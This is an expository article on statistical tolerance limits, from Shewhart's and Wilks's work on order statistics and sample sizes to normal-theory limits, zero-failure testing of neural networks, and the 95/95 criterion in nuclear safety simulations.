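# Statistical Tolerance Limits and Probabilistic Guarantees for Learned Models

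## What a tolerance limit promises

A tolerance limit is a number calculated from a random sample so that, with a stated confidence, at least a stated fraction of the population lies on one side of it. This is a one-sided limit, and it can be an upper or a lower bound. Two-sided limits are a pair of numbers with at least the stated fraction between them. Engineers in mass production needed such limits in the 1930s, and the American statistician Samuel Wilks worked out the mathematics in 1941 and 1942. The method later spread to environmental monitoring, workplace health and nuclear safety. Since 2023 researchers have also applied it to neural networks, to bound the fraction of a region of inputs that can make a network go wrong.

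### Shewhart's question

The engineering problem came from Walter Shewhart of Bell Telephone Laboratories, who founded the statistical control of manufacturing quality. Shewhart (1939), in *Statistical Method from the Viewpoint of Quality Control*, traced the factory tolerance through three stages. The first makers of interchangeable parts, in the late eighteenth century, tried to make every part exactly alike. By about 1840 manufacturers had settled for a "go" gauge, which set a limit on one side, and by about 1870 for "go, no-go" gauges, which set a limit on each side. Some parts still fell outside the limits, and scrapping them cost money. An engineer who wanted to use materials efficiently therefore had to know both the limits and the percentage of the output that would fall within them.

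Manufacturers cannot always find that percentage by inspecting every part, because some tests destroy the part. To check how fast a fuse blows or how much load a steel strand can bear, they have to blow the fuse or snap the strand, so they test a few and infer the quality of the rest. According to Shewhart, the share of bad parts a design could tolerate was usually less than 1%, and often less than 0.1%.

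Textbooks of the day seemed to offer a method for setting such limits, and Shewhart tried it on a bowl of numbered chips whose values followed a normal distribution. He drew eleven chips and used a rule from a 1937 physics treatise to set limits that should have contained half of the averages of later samples of four. When he drew 100 such samples, only 27 of their averages fell within the limits. In another trial, he drew samples of four and set limits three estimated standard deviations either side of each sample's average, which would cover 99.73% of the bowl if the estimates were perfect. One pair of limits covered only 12% of the bowl, and the average coverage over 1,000 samples was 93%.

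Shewhart concluded that, for tolerance limits, "there is no royal small sample road". He thought an engineer would need at least 100 measurements and more likely 1,000, even from a process as stable as drawing chips from a bowl. He based this judgement on experiment and had no formula relating the number of measurements to how much an engineer could trust the limits.

### Fifty-nine parts

A hypothetical factory makes steel pins by the hundred thousand, and an inspector wants an upper limit on their diameter. The population is every pin the process produces. The inspector draws an independent random sample of 59 pins, meaning that every pin has the same chance of selection and no pick influences another. The sample's mean diameter is 10.000 mm, its standard deviation is 0.020 mm, and its thickest pin measures 10.046 mm. The inspector can then state with 95% confidence that at least 95% of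 all the pins are no thicker than 10.046 mm.

The two percentages do different work. One is the covered fraction, R: the least share of the population that, according to the statement, lies within the limit. The other is the confidence, 1 − δ, and it belongs to the procedure before anyone has measured a pin. Imagine a great many inspectors, each of whom takes 59 pins from the same process and adopts the largest diameter as the limit. About 95 in 100 of them will end up with a limit that covers at least 95% of the pins. The others will have had an unlucky draw, with no really thick pins in it, and their limits will be too low. Nothing in the measurements shows an inspector which group he or she is in. (How much the 95% is worth to someone who already has a particular result in hand is a harder matter.)

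In symbols, write U for the limit, which varies from sample to sample, and X for the diameter of a fresh pin. Then U is an upper tolerance limit if

P_sample { P( X ≤ U | sample ) ≥ R } ≥ 1 − δ.

The inner probability is the share of the population below the limit, once the sample has fixed that limit. The outer probability is taken over all the samples the inspector might have drawn. Krishnamoorthy and Mathew (2009), in *Statistical Tolerance Regions*, give the same definition but require the outer probability to equal the stated confidence level. When the limit is the largest of the sampled pins, the confidence seldom equals a round figure exactly, because the number of pins must be whole. It is 95.15% for 59 pins and just under 95% for 58. They also describe U, equivalently and often more conveniently, as an upper confidence limit for a quantile, here the diameter that exactly 95% of pins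 do not exceed.

Two features of the pin example explain much of the method's later use. First, the inspector did not use the average or standard deviation, or assume a bell curve. The statement would hold even if the distribution of diameters were lopsided, or had two clumps because two machines made the pins, provided that the 59 pins were independent draws from the population. Statisticians call such a limit distribution-free. Second, the required sample of 59 does not depend on the size of the population, as long as the population is large. It is the same for a hundred thousand pins or a hundred million.

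### Three intervals from the same pins

Statistics students usually learn about confidence intervals before tolerance intervals. *Statistical Intervals* (Meeker, Hahn and Escobar, 2017) includes prediction and tolerance intervals among those that practitioners often need but introductory courses often neglect. This neglect leads people to use a confidence interval for a question it doesn't answer.

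A 95% confidence interval for the mean diameter of the pins runs from about 9.995 to 10.005 mm. A buyer could use it to estimate how much steel a million pins will use, but it is no help in fitting a single pin into a hole, because most pins have diameters outside it. Taking a hundred times as many measurements would make the interval ten times narrower, but the pins would vary just as much.

Shewhart stressed this point because the theory of small samples had recently become fashionable. Its founder, who published as "Student" in 1908, had shown how to calculate a valid interval for a mean from a few values. Shewhart tested this method on the bowl too. He took 100 samples of four, calculated from each the interval that should include the true mean half of the time, and found that 51 of the intervals did. Each sample gave a new interval for the same true mean. A manufacturer instead needs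 one fixed pair of limits, and wants to know how many future parts will fall between them.

A prediction interval concerns the next pin. Suppose the third-thickest of the 59 pins measures 10.034 mm. The next pin will exceed that only if it is one of the three thickest of all 60. It is equally likely to hold any rank among them, so the chance of this is 3 in 60, or 5%, and 10.034 mm is a 95% upper prediction limit.

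The prediction limit of 10.034 mm is the third-largest of the 59 measured values. On average over all possible samples of 59, the third-largest value covers 95% of the population. For the one sample that the inspector has, it may easily cover less, because the confidence that it covers at least 95% is only 57%. The average reaches 95% because higher coverage in some samples offsets lower coverage in others. For a tolerance limit, the inspector has to use the thickest pin in the sample, which raises the limit by 0.012 mm to protect against a sample with too few thick pins.

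In *Confidence and Tolerance Intervals for the Normal Distribution* (1952), the statistician Frank Proschan showed that a confidence interval for one future observation is identical to a tolerance interval that holds only on average. His example was an engineer who measures 30 batteries, finds a mean of 7.52 volts and a standard deviation of 0.90, and wants limits that will contain 95% of all the batteries on average. If the voltages follow a bell curve, those limits are 2.079 standard deviations either side of the mean, from 5.65 to 9.39 volts. To be 95% confident of covering at least 95% of the batteries, the engineer needs wider limits from the same data, about 2.55 standard deviations either side, or roughly 5.2 to 9.8 volts.

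Krishnamoorthy and Mathew make the comparison with measurements of lead in the air from 15 areas of a laboratory. The logarithms of the levels fit a normal distribution. If x̄ is the sample mean of the logarithms, s is their standard deviation, n is the number of measurements and t is a multiplier from Student's tables, then the upper confidence limit for the mean is x̄ + t·s/√n, and the upper prediction limit for a single area is x̄ + t·s·√(1 + 1/n). As n grows, the margin above x̄ shrinks to zero in the confidence limit, but in the prediction limit it approaches a fixed multiple of the population's standard deviation. A health inspector who has to decide whether at least 95% of the lead levels are below a legal threshold can use neither limit. Krishnamoorthy and Mathew explain that the inspector has to calculate an upper tolerance limit and check that it falls below the threshold.

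### Wilks's two papers

Samuel Wilks (1906–1964) grew up on a farm near Little Elm, Texas. He took a degree in architecture but turned to mathematics because he feared his eyesight was too poor for the profession. He earned a doctorate at Iowa in 1931 and then spent a year at Columbia University, where he came to know Shewhart, according to the University of St Andrews' short biography, *Samuel Stanley Wilks*. He taught at Princeton from 1933 until his death. From 1938 to 1949 he edited the *Annals of Mathematical Statistics*, which published both of his papers on tolerance limits.

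According to Frederick Mosteller's encyclopedia entry *Wilks, S. S.* (1968), Shewhart had asked for ways to make guarantees about mass-produced lots of parts. In a 1941 paper, Wilks recast this as the question of how many measurements one must take for limits read off the sample to contain at least a given fraction of the population, with a given probability. His answer used order statistics, which are sample values identified by their rank, such as the smallest or the second largest. In Mosteller's example, with ten measurements from any continuous population, the probability is 0.62 that at least 80% of the population lies between the smallest and the largest. Wilks also worked out limits for populations that follow a bell curve, as the Complete Dictionary of Scientific Biography's *Wilks, Samuel Stanley* (2008) records, and calculated how much efficiency an analyst loses by not assuming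 one.

In his 1942 paper, Wilks replaced the population with a second sample. A customer who receives 20 pins cares about those 20 rather than the millions that the process might produce. So Wilks asked how probable it is that at least a given share of the next N observations will lie beyond a chosen order statistic of the first sample, or between two of them. For the pins, the chance that all of the next 20 are thinner than the thickest of the 59 in the first sample is 59 in 79, about 75%. When N is 1, the problem is that of the prediction interval, and as N grows without limit, it becomes the 1941 problem about the whole population.

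### From parts to learned models

A learned model is a function: it takes an input, usually a list of numbers, and returns an output. A training program, rather than a person, produces the function's rule by adjusting many internal numbers, called weights, until the outputs fit a set of examples. In a neural network, the input passes through layers of simple arithmetic governed by those weights. Anyone can run the arithmetic for one input, but it is much harder to say how the network behaves across all the inputs it might receive, a difficulty that resembles Shewhart's with the fuses.

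Suppose a small network controls the brake of a delivery robot. Its two inputs are the distance to the nearest obstacle and the robot's speed, and its output is a braking force between 0 and 1. The designers want the force to be at least 0.8 whenever the obstacle is between 1 and 2 metres away and the speed is between 1 and 1.5 metres per second. A requirement like this, which relates inputs to outputs and which each input either satisfies or violates, is called a property. Inputs that satisfy it are safe, and the rest are unsafe. The distance and speed intervals form a rectangle of possible inputs. Researchers call such a region a box, however many dimensions it has.

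There are two ways to learn about the box. One is formal verification, a mathematical proof that the property holds for every input in the box. The box contains infinitely many points, so a proof cannot check them one at a time. A verification program may instead pass the whole box through the network at once, calculating at each layer a range wide enough to include every possible value. If the lowest braking force in the final range is at least 0.8, the proof is complete. Often the ranges are too wide to be conclusive, and the program has to divide the box into pieces and repeat the calculation on each. For large networks, the work can become unmanageable.

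The other way, Wilks's, is to pick 59 points at random in the box, run the network on each, and note the braking force. If the weakest of the 59 forces is 0.83, then with 95% confidence at least 95% of the box's area yields a force of 0.83 or more, and so satisfies the property. The tester needs no access to the weights, and 59 runs are enough regardless of how many weights the network has or how many dimensions the box has. This guarantee is weaker than a proof in two ways. The sample may have been unlucky, and even if it was not, up to 5% of the box may be unsafe. The unsafe points could all lie in one patch, measuring for example 10 centimetres by 0.25 metres per second, and a robot that entered that patch would brake too weakly every time.

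In one respect, someone testing a network is better off than a factory inspector. Shewhart warned that a large sample is reliable only when the values behave like random draws from a bowl, a condition he called statistical control. He also warned that real measurements seldom meet this condition. He took 2,885 measurements of the speed of light from one of the most careful experiments of the 1930s and plotted the averages of successive groups. If only chance had been at work, each average would have had about a three in a thousand probability of falling outside his limits. Four of the 46 did, so something other than chance had been shifting the results.

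A tester with a computer can choose the sampling distribution, which is the rule a random number generator uses to pick the inputs, and can easily make the draws independent. The covered fraction is measured under that distribution. If the tester draws points evenly over the box, 95% coverage means 95% of the box's area, and the robot may spend most of its operating time in the other 5%.

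## Calculating the sample size

The calculation behind the inspector's figure of 59 pins also gives the sample size for any other covered fraction and confidence level. The shape of the distribution does not matter because the calculation uses only each pin's rank in the population, not its diameter.

### From diameters to ranks

A pin's population rank is the share of all pins that are no thicker than it. A pin of median diameter has rank 0.5, and a pin has rank 0.95 if 5% of all pins are thicker. The rank is U = F(X), where X is the pin's diameter and F is the cumulative distribution function of the diameters.

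When the inspector picks a pin at random, the chance that its rank is below 0.95 is 95%, and the chance that it is below 0.3 is 30%. In statistical terms, the rank is uniform on the interval from 0 to 1. This follows from the definition of a rank, so it holds for any continuous distribution, whether lopsided or bell-shaped. In practice, continuous means that no two pins have exactly the same diameter.

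If the inspector adopts the thickest sampled pin as the limit, the share of the population that the limit covers is simply that pin's rank. The limit covers less than R only if all n sampled pins have ranks below R. Each pin has probability R of this, and the draws are independent, so

P(limit covers less than R) = R^n, and the confidence is 1 − R^n.

For 59 pins and R = 0.95, R^n is 0.0485, which gives the 95.15% confidence of the pin example. To find the sample size for a chosen confidence 1 − δ, set R^n equal to δ and solve:

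n ≥ ln δ / ln R.

With δ = 0.05 and R = 0.95, the right-hand side is 58.4, so the inspector rounds up to 59. A lower limit set at the thinnest pin requires the same sample size.

### Limits on both sides

A pin can also be too thin, so suppose the inspector wants at least 95% of the population to lie between the thinnest and the thickest pin in the sample. The coverage is now the largest rank minus the smallest, so pins missed at either end reduce it. The two ends have to be treated together because, as Krishnamoorthy and Mathew stress, computing such a pair of limits does not reduce to finding confidence limits for particular quantiles, as computing a single limit does.

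Let u be the smallest rank in the sample. Any of the n pins may be the one that has it. The interval covers less than R if the other n − 1 ranks all lie above u but less than R above it. As long as u is below 1 − R, each of the other pins falls in that stretch with probability R. Once u is above 1 − R, less than R of the population remains above it, and the interval falls short wherever the other pins lie. Adding up over all values of u gives

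P(interval covers less than R) = ∫₀^(1−R) n·R^(n−1) du + ∫_(1−R)^1 n(1 − u)^(n−1) du = n(1 − R)R^(n−1) + R^n.

The confidence is one minus this:

1 − nR^(n−1) + (n − 1)R^n.

For R = 0.95, the confidence first reaches 95% at n = 93. No simple rearrangement of the formula gives n directly. *Wilks tolerance limit sample sizes* describes a procedure for finding n and discusses its accuracy, but a modern computer can simply increase n by one until the confidence is high enough.

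With 93 pins, the missing 5% might not be split equally between the ends, and could even all be at the thick end. An engineer who needs to limit each end separately needs what Krishnamoorthy and Mathew call an equal-tailed interval, with no more than 2.5% of the population below the lower limit and no more than 2.5% above the upper one. The thinnest and thickest pins meet both conditions with probability 1 − 2(0.975)^n + (0.95)^n, which reaches 95% at 146 pins.

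### Any pair of order statistics

Setting the limit at the thickest pin makes it sensitive to a single odd pin. An inspector with extra pins may prefer to use the second- or third-thickest, and a general formula covers these cases.

The 59 sampled pins divide the scale of population ranks into 60 blocks: one below the thinnest pin, 58 between neighbours and one above the thickest. If 60 points are scattered at random around a circle, and the circle is cut at one of them and straightened, the other 59 become random points on a line and the 60 arcs become the 60 blocks. The arcs are interchangeable, so each block contains 1/60 of the population on average, and the distribution of a group's total size depends only on how many blocks it contains.

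The coverage therefore depends only on how many blocks the limits leave out. Murphy called this number m in *Non-Parametric Tolerance Limits* (1948). A single limit at the thickest pin leaves out one block. The interval from the thinnest pin to the thickest leaves out two, as does a single limit at the second-thickest pin, so both need 93 pins.

Between the r-th and the s-th smallest of n values, the coverage follows a beta distribution, a standard family of curves on the interval from 0 to 1, with parameters s − r and n − s + r + 1. In terms of blocks, the parameters are n − m + 1 and m. The confidence that the coverage is at least R is

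1 − I_R(n − m + 1, m),

where I is the incomplete beta function, the area under the beta curve up to R. Before computers this was tedious to evaluate, so Murphy drew graphs of the least coverage for confidences of 90%, 95% and 99%, for samples of up to 500 and for up to 100 blocks left out.

The same number comes from a binomial calculation that is easier to picture. The fourth-thickest sampled pin covers at least 95% of the population if at least four of the sampled pins come from the thickest 5%. In general, the confidence is the probability that at least m of n random draws come from a part of the population that makes up 1 − R of the whole:

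confidence = Σ (from i = m to n) C(n, i)·(1 − R)^i·R^(n−i),

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i items from n. For 95% coverage at 95% confidence, the required samples are 59 for the thickest pin, 93 for the second-thickest, 124 for the third and 153 for the fourth. Commercial statistics programs find their limits with sums like this one. For two-sided intervals, both NCSS's *Tolerance Intervals* and Minitab's *Methods and formulas for Tolerance Intervals (Normal Distribution)* describe choosing the two values at equal distances from the ends of the sample.

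The calculation is needed because an interval that contains a given share of the sample can cover a smaller share of the population. The Entropic Thoughts blog post *Wilks’ Tolerance Intervals* uses an example with 28 values, where the middle 90% lies between the 1.4th and 26.6th values, found by interpolation. According to the beta formula, the confidence that this interval covers 90% of the population is only about 35%.

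Block counting also works for several outputs at once, which nuclear safety analysts later needed, and for some regions whose shape depends on the data.

### Ties

The argument from ranks assumed that no two pins are equal, but real gauges round their readings, so ties can occur. A network that controls a brake may also return a force of exactly 1 for a large part of its inputs. Early proofs required the population to have a continuous probability density. Scheffe and Tukey (1945), in *Non-Parametric Estimation. I. Validation of Order Statistics*, showed that a continuous cumulative distribution function is enough, and then modified the limits so that they hold for any distribution.

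When pins can tie, the confidence is at least 1 − R^n instead of exactly 1 − R^n. If we give each pin a random number to break ties, the formulas are exact for the resulting order. But a limit of "no thicker than 10.05 mm" includes every pin that ties with the limit, whatever its random number, so the true coverage is equal or higher. The paper on *tolerance*, a package for the statistical language R, also uses "at least" in its definitions of limits for discrete distributions.

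However, the wording of the limit now matters, because if every pin gives the same reading, all of them are "no thicker than" the thickest pin in the sample, but none is "thinner than" it.

### How many samples

The table gives the smallest samples that meet some common requirements, using the extreme values of the sample as limits.

| Covered fraction R | Confidence 1 − δ | One-sided | Two-sided |
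|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 95% | 29 | 46 |
| 95% | 95% | 59 | 93 |
| 95% | 99% | 90 | 130 |
| 99% | 95% | 299 | 473 |
| 99% | 99% | 459 | 662 |
| 99.5% | 99.9% | 1,379 | 1,843 |

Printed tables have long listed these sample sizes. One, *Nonparametric Tolerance Limits*, credits Wilks with the general procedure and includes the one-sided values 29, 59 and 90. Readers need to check which percentage is coverage and which is confidence, since 95% coverage at 99% confidence takes 90 samples, while 99% coverage at 95% confidence takes 299.

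Mixing up the columns is a more damaging mistake. An inspector who measures 59 pins and reports the thinnest and thickest as a two-sided interval has only 80% confidence that it covers 95% of the population. One in five such intervals will cover less than that, rather than the one in twenty the inspector expects. To keep 95% confidence, the inspector would have to lower the covered fraction to 92.2%.

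Raising the confidence of a guarantee takes far fewer extra pins than raising its coverage, R. Each extra pin multiplies δ, the chance of a bad limit, by R, so n grows with the logarithm of 1/δ. At R = 0.95, going from 95% to 99.5% confidence makes a bad limit ten times rarer and raises the one-sided sample from 59 to 104 pins. Another 45 pins make it ten times rarer again.

Coverage is much more expensive. When R is close to 1, −ln R is almost equal to 1 − R, and the formula becomes

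n ≈ ln(1/δ) / (1 − R).

At 95% confidence, the numerator is almost exactly 3. An inspector therefore needs about 300 samples to allow 1% of the pins to exceed the limit, about 3,000 to allow 0.1%, and about three million to allow one in a million. Samples this large are unavoidable without further assumptions, because a sample is unlikely to include a one-in-a-million pin until it contains about a million pins.

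A sample that meets the requirement may still give a limit far higher than necessary. With 59 pins, there is a 45% chance that more than 99% of the population is no thicker than the thickest pin in the sample, and a manufacturer who designs for that diameter may be allowing for pins that hardly ever occur. R. L. Kirkpatrick, a statistician at the engineering company Bendix, published tables in 1977 for a stricter requirement, that the coverage should probably be within a chosen distance of the target, above or below. A larger sample makes this possible, with the limit set some way in from the sample's extreme value.

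### The next 59 pins

Wilks's 1942 question concerns the next N pins instead of the whole population, and its simplest case can be solved without an integral. Each of the n old pins and N new ones is equally likely to be the thickest of them all, so the chance that the thickest is an old pin, and therefore that no new pin exceeds the old maximum, is n/(n + N). When both samples contain 59 pins, this chance is one half. The chance that all the new pins lie between the old minimum and the old maximum is lower, about a quarter.

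The 95/95 guarantee is about the proportion of the population within the limit. A limit that covers 95% or even 98% of the population still leaves some pins outside it, and a long enough series of new pins will probably include one. To be 95% sure that all the next N pins stay below the limit, the inspector needs a first sample of 19N pins, or 1,121 pins for a second sample of 59.

The prospects are much better if a few exceptions are acceptable. More than j of the new pins exceed the old maximum only if the j + 1 thickest pins in the combined row are all new, so

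P(at most j of the next N exceed the limit) = 1 − C(N, j + 1)/C(n + N, j + 1).

After a first sample of 59, there is a 37% chance that all of the next 100 pins are within the limit, and a 94% chance that at least 95 of them are. As the number of future pins, N, grows, the chance that at least 95% of them are within the limit approaches 95.15%, the figure for the whole population.

Ogawa (1948), in *或Order Statisticの問題に就いて* ("On a problem of order statistics"), solved the problem independently in Tokyo. A colleague looking for strains of mould from which to make penicillin had asked how the best values in two samples would compare. Ogawa answered by treating this as a question about order, and noted that for samples of equal size the chance of one half agreed with common sense. He then applied the method to piano wire, treating a wire as a row of test pieces of equal length. He asked how many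 pieces must be broken to be 99% sure that at least 99% of the wire is stronger than the weakest piece tested. For a very long wire, the answer is 459. He found Wilks's paper only afterwards, in a volume of the *Annals of Mathematical Statistics* that the United States had donated to the University of Tokyo's library.

Ogawa was not satisfied with either solution. A user of piano wire would like to know the strength of the weakest piece in the whole wire, and Ogawa pointed out that this requires knowing the form of the distribution. Distribution-free limits bound how much of the population lies beyond them, but not how far beyond.

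### Passing and failing

The delivery robot's designers required a braking force of at least 0.8 throughout a box of distances and speeds. A tester can record just whether each random input meets this requirement, scoring a safe input as 0 and an unsafe one as 1. If all 59 scores are 0, the largest score is 0, and it serves as an upper tolerance limit. This means that, with 95% confidence, at least 95% of the box has a score no higher than 0 and is therefore safe. The scores are tied, but Scheffe and Tukey's result covers ties.

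This is the zero-failure test. The tester accepts the box if none of n random inputs violates the property, and rejects it otherwise. The sample size can also be derived without order statistics. If less than a fraction R of the box is safe, the probability that n random inputs are all safe is less than R^n. When n is at least ln δ / ln R, the test accepts such a box with probability less than δ.

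A pass gives the tester less information than the measured forces. If the weakest of the 59 forces is 0.83, the tolerance limit is 0.83, which leaves some margin above the requirement. The tester couldn't determine that margin from the pass alone, because a weakest force of 0.801 would also pass.

The test is also harsh on good boxes. If 99% of a box is safe, it still fails a test of 59 inputs 45% of the time. The remedy is to draw more inputs and allow some failures. When k of n inputs fail, the largest unsafe fraction p that is compatible with the result at confidence 1 − δ is the solution of

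Σ (from i = 0 to k) C(n, i)·p^i·(1 − p)^(n−i) = δ.

The left-hand side is the probability of k or fewer failures when the unsafe fraction is p. For any larger p, that probability would be less than δ. Statisticians call this value of p the exact binomial or Clopper–Pearson bound, after the two men who published it in 1934. When k = 0, it reduces to p = 1 − δ^(1/n), which is roughly 3/n at 95% confidence.

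The bound is a tolerance limit in another form. Krishnamoorthy and Mathew explain how to convert one to the other when bounding how often a value exceeds a threshold, such as a legal exposure limit in a factory. They take the largest covered fraction whose upper tolerance limit is still below the threshold. One minus that fraction is an upper confidence limit for the share of values above the threshold. If k sampled values exceed the threshold, the largest that doesn't is the (k + 1)th from the top. Using it as the tolerance limit leaves out k + 1 of Murphy's blocks, so the sample sizes are the same as before. To show that at most 5% of a box is unsafe, a tester needs 59 inputs with no failures, 93 with one, 124 with two or 153 with three. A box that is 99% safe passes the 153-input test 93% of the time.

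With only 59 inputs, one failure raises the bound on the unsafe fraction from 5.0% to 7.8%, and two raise it to 10.3%.

Testers commonly get the bound wrong in two ways. The first is to read a two-sided Clopper–Pearson interval, which many programs print, as a one-sided bound. The two-sided interval divides δ equally between its ends, so for 59 inputs without a failure, the upper end of the 95% interval is 6.1%, which makes the evidence look weaker than it is. The second mistake makes the evidence look stronger. Suppose a tester draws 59 inputs, sees one failure, and draws 34 more in the hope of passing the 93-input test. If exactly 5% of the box is unsafe, a tester who follows this plan has a 7.5% chance of passing one test or the other, above the 5% that either test would allow by itself. The tester has to fix n before looking at the results, or use a method designed for sampling in stages.

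### What a bell curve saves

If the diameters are known to follow a normal distribution, the inspector can set limits from the mean and standard deviation, which draw on every measurement in the sample. Wald and Wolfowitz (1946), in *Tolerance Limits for a Normal Distribution*, gave a convenient approximation for the two-sided case. The limits are x̄ ± k·s, where x̄ is the sample mean, s is the sample standard deviation and

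k = r·√((n − 1)/χ²).

The factor r allows for error in the sample mean. It is the half-width, in standard deviations, of an interval that covers the fraction R of a normal population when its centre is 1/√n standard deviations from the population mean, which is the typical error of a sample mean. The square root allows for the possibility that s is too small. When scaled, s² follows a chi-squared distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom, and χ² is the value that a variable with this distribution exceeds with probability 1 − δ.

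The 59 pins had a mean of 10.000 mm and a standard deviation of 0.020 mm. For 95% coverage at 95% confidence, r is 1.98 and the square root is 1.18, so k is 2.34 and the limits are 9.953 and 10.047 mm. Without assuming a normal distribution, the inspector would have needed 93 pins to set two-sided limits with the same coverage and confidence.

Assuming a normal distribution reduces the required sample size most when samples are small. Ten pins are enough for normal limits, with k = 3.38, whereas the thickest of ten pins covers 95% of an arbitrary population with only 40% confidence. The engineer in Proschan's example had 30 batteries and could claim 95% confidence by assuming a normal distribution. The interval from the lowest to the highest of the 30 voltages would have given 45% confidence. Normal limits also vary less from sample to sample. If pin diameters are normally distributed, the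 thickest of 59 pins is on average about 2.3 standard deviations above the population mean, while the one-sided normal limit from the same pins averages about 2.0. The true 95th percentile is 1.64 standard deviations above the mean.

Wald and Wolfowitz's approximate formula is accurate in practice, but they did not consider whether the true confidence converges to the stated one as the sample grows. Ellison pointed out in 1964, in *On Two-Sided Tolerance Intervals for a Normal Distribution*, that some readers had credited them with a proof that it does. Krishnamoorthy and Mathew's book includes tables of exact factors, which make the approximation unnecessary.

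A wrong assumption about the shape of the distribution is a much more serious problem, and it gets worse further out in the tail. Suppose lifetimes follow an exponential distribution, which has a long right tail and a standard deviation equal to its mean. An analyst who assumes the distribution is normal, and has enough data to know the mean and standard deviation exactly, will put the upper 95% limit 1.64 standard deviations above the mean. But 7.1% of lifetimes exceed that limit instead of 5%. At the supposed 99% limit, 3.6% exceed it instead of 1%, and at the 99.9% limit, 1.7% exceed it instead of 0.1%, which is 17 times too many.

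If the measurements are not normally distributed, collecting more of them does not correct the normal limits. As the sample grows, the limits converge to the wrong values, and the chance that they cover the stated fraction falls towards zero. The central limit theorem makes averages of many measurements roughly normal, but a tolerance limit has to cover individual measurements, to which the theorem does not apply. The normality assumption is also hard to check where it matters. An analyst needs several observations beyond the 99.9% point to check the curve there, which requires several thousand observations in all, and a sample that large is already enough to compute the distribution-free limit.

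Some engineers compromise by assuming something about the distribution's shape, but less than normality. Engineers who certify aircraft materials use "basis values", which are lower tolerance limits on strength at 95% confidence. A B-basis value covers 90% of the population and an A-basis value covers 99%, so the distribution-free method needs 29 specimens for the first and 299 for the second, and each specimen has to be broken. *Extended Hanson-Koopmans*, a guide to the cmstatr software package for such work, describes a method that requires only that the negative logarithm of the cumulative distribution function be convex, as it is for the normal and many skewed distributions. The method combines two order statistics with a calculated factor. The resulting limit can lie below the strength of the weakest specimen tested, so the method can work with fewer specimens than Wilks's formula requires.

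## Tolerance limits for computer simulations in nuclear safety

Engineers cannot break the main cooling pipe of a nuclear reactor 59 times, the way they can break 29 specimens of an aircraft material. They simulate the accident with a large computer program, which the industry calls a code. Since the early 2000s, many nuclear engineers have applied Wilks's method for measured parts to the results of these runs.

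### A sample of simulated accidents

In a loss-of-coolant accident, a pipe breaks and the water that cools the reactor core escapes. The fuel heats up until emergency pumps can refill the reactor. The fuel is held in metal tubes called cladding. In the United States, the peak cladding temperature in such an accident has to stay below 2,200 °F (1,204 °C) to keep the tubes from becoming brittle and falling apart.

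Nobody knows in advance how large the break will be or what state the plant will be in when it happens. The older approach was to choose pessimistic assumptions throughout. Pál and Makai (2002), in *Remarks on statistical aspects of safety analysis of complex systems*, point out that because the physics is nonlinear, an engineer often can't tell which of two cases is worse, and two assumptions that are each pessimistic alone may not be pessimistic together. The alternative is a "best estimate" analysis, which simulates the accident as realistically as possible and then accounts for the uncertainty.

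The analyst lists the uncertain inputs, such as the size of the break or the rate at which steam carries heat away, and gives each a probability distribution, usually by engineering judgement. For each run, a random number generator picks a value for every input from its distribution, and the code simulates the accident and computes the peak cladding temperature. The highest temperature from 59 runs is an upper tolerance limit with 95% coverage and 95% confidence, which the industry writes as 95/95. If this limit is below 2,200 °F, the plant meets the temperature criterion.

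With random sampling, the number of runs needed does not depend on the number of uncertain inputs. Testing every combination of three values for each of 20 inputs, by contrast, would take about 3.5 billion runs. Each random run draws a value for every input and returns a single temperature, which is one random draw from the population of temperatures that the code could produce. Adding another input may change the distribution of those temperatures, but Wilks's formula holds for any distribution. The inputs may even depend on one another, as long as the runs are independent.

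The guarantee depends on the input distributions, because they define the population. In *Non-Parametric Order Statistics* (2015), M. A. Shockling, an engineer at Westinghouse, gives the example of an analyst who wants to cover 95% of the accidents that might happen in January and so has to draw the containment temperature from January conditions. If the engineers misjudge a distribution, more simulation runs will not correct the error.

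### How regulators came to accept it

In 1988 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) changed its rules to allow realistic calculations if the analysis accounted for uncertainty and showed a "high level of probability" of meeting the criteria. Its 1989 guidance proposed 95% as high enough but did not specify how to demonstrate this from a limited number of runs. The industry came to interpret the requirement as 95% probability with 95% confidence.

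One way was to fit a response surface, a simple formula that approximates the code, and then sample the formula many thousands of times. But the number of code runs needed to fit the surface grows with the number of inputs. *Comparison of Realistic Large Break LOCA Analyses of a 3-Loop Westinghouse Plant* (Frepoli, Muftuoglu and colleagues, 2004) compared this technique with direct statistical sampling on the same plant. Guba, Makai and Pál had published a general framework for applying Wilks's formula to safety analysis in 2003, and Shockling dates the industry's move towards order statistics from that paper. Westinghouse's order-statistics method, ASTRUM, has since been used for many operating plants.

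The 95/95 standard is still in use. On April 29, 2026, the NRC accepted an analysis of fuel that utilities want to leave in reactors for longer than usual. Such fuel tends to crumble in an accident, and the fragments could escape if the cladding burst. The NRC's *Safety Evaluation by the Office of Nuclear Reactor Regulation* concludes "with 95 percent probability at 95 percent confidence" that the cladding does not rupture in small and medium-sized breaks. The engineers simulated composite plants, which combined unfavourable values of the most important features of real plants. In a comparison, each composite's peak temperature was between 7 and 134 °F higher than that of the hottest eligible plant in its class. A utility that wants to rely on the result must show that its plant lies within the composite's limits, or justify any feature that does not. The statistical guarantee therefore applies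 to a simulated plant, and extending it to a real one requires an engineering argument.

### Several limits at once

The safety criteria limit cladding oxidation as well as temperature, and the same 59 runs produce a figure for both. Whether 59 runs are enough for two criteria was later disputed.

Pál and Makai argued that testing the outputs separately can mislead. In one of their examples, two of 100 simulated runs exceed the first limit and two others exceed the second. Taken separately, each output stays within its limit in at least 93.8% of cases, with 95% confidence. But four runs exceed one of the limits, so the share of cases that meet both may be as low as 91.1% at the same confidence level.

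Their solution uses an extension of Wilks's method that Abraham Wald published in 1943. The analyst takes the highest temperature as the first limit, sets that run aside, and takes the highest oxidation among the remaining runs as the second limit. The temperature limit excludes one of the blocks into which the sample divides the population. The remaining runs are random draws from the part of the population below that limit, so the oxidation limit excludes one more block. Two outputs therefore require 93 runs for 95/95, and three require 124. If every output also needs a lower limit, one, two and three outputs require 93, 153 and 207 runs.

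Nutt and Wallis (2004), in *Evaluation of nuclear safety from the outputs of computer codes*, objected that the regulations set a separate criterion for each output. On this reading, the analyst has to show that each computed limit is above the 95th percentile of its own output, and it does not matter what share of the runs lies below both limits together. The confidence then depends on how the outputs are correlated. For two outputs and N runs it is

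1 − 2R^N + q^N,

where R is 0.95 and q is the chance that a single run lies below both 95th percentiles. The claim fails if no run exceeds the first percentile or if none exceeds the second, each of which has probability R^N. The last term corrects for counting twice the case in which no run exceeds either. If the outputs rise and fall in perfect step, q is 0.95 and 59 runs are enough. If they are independent, or if high values of one never occur with high values of the other, the analyst needs 72.

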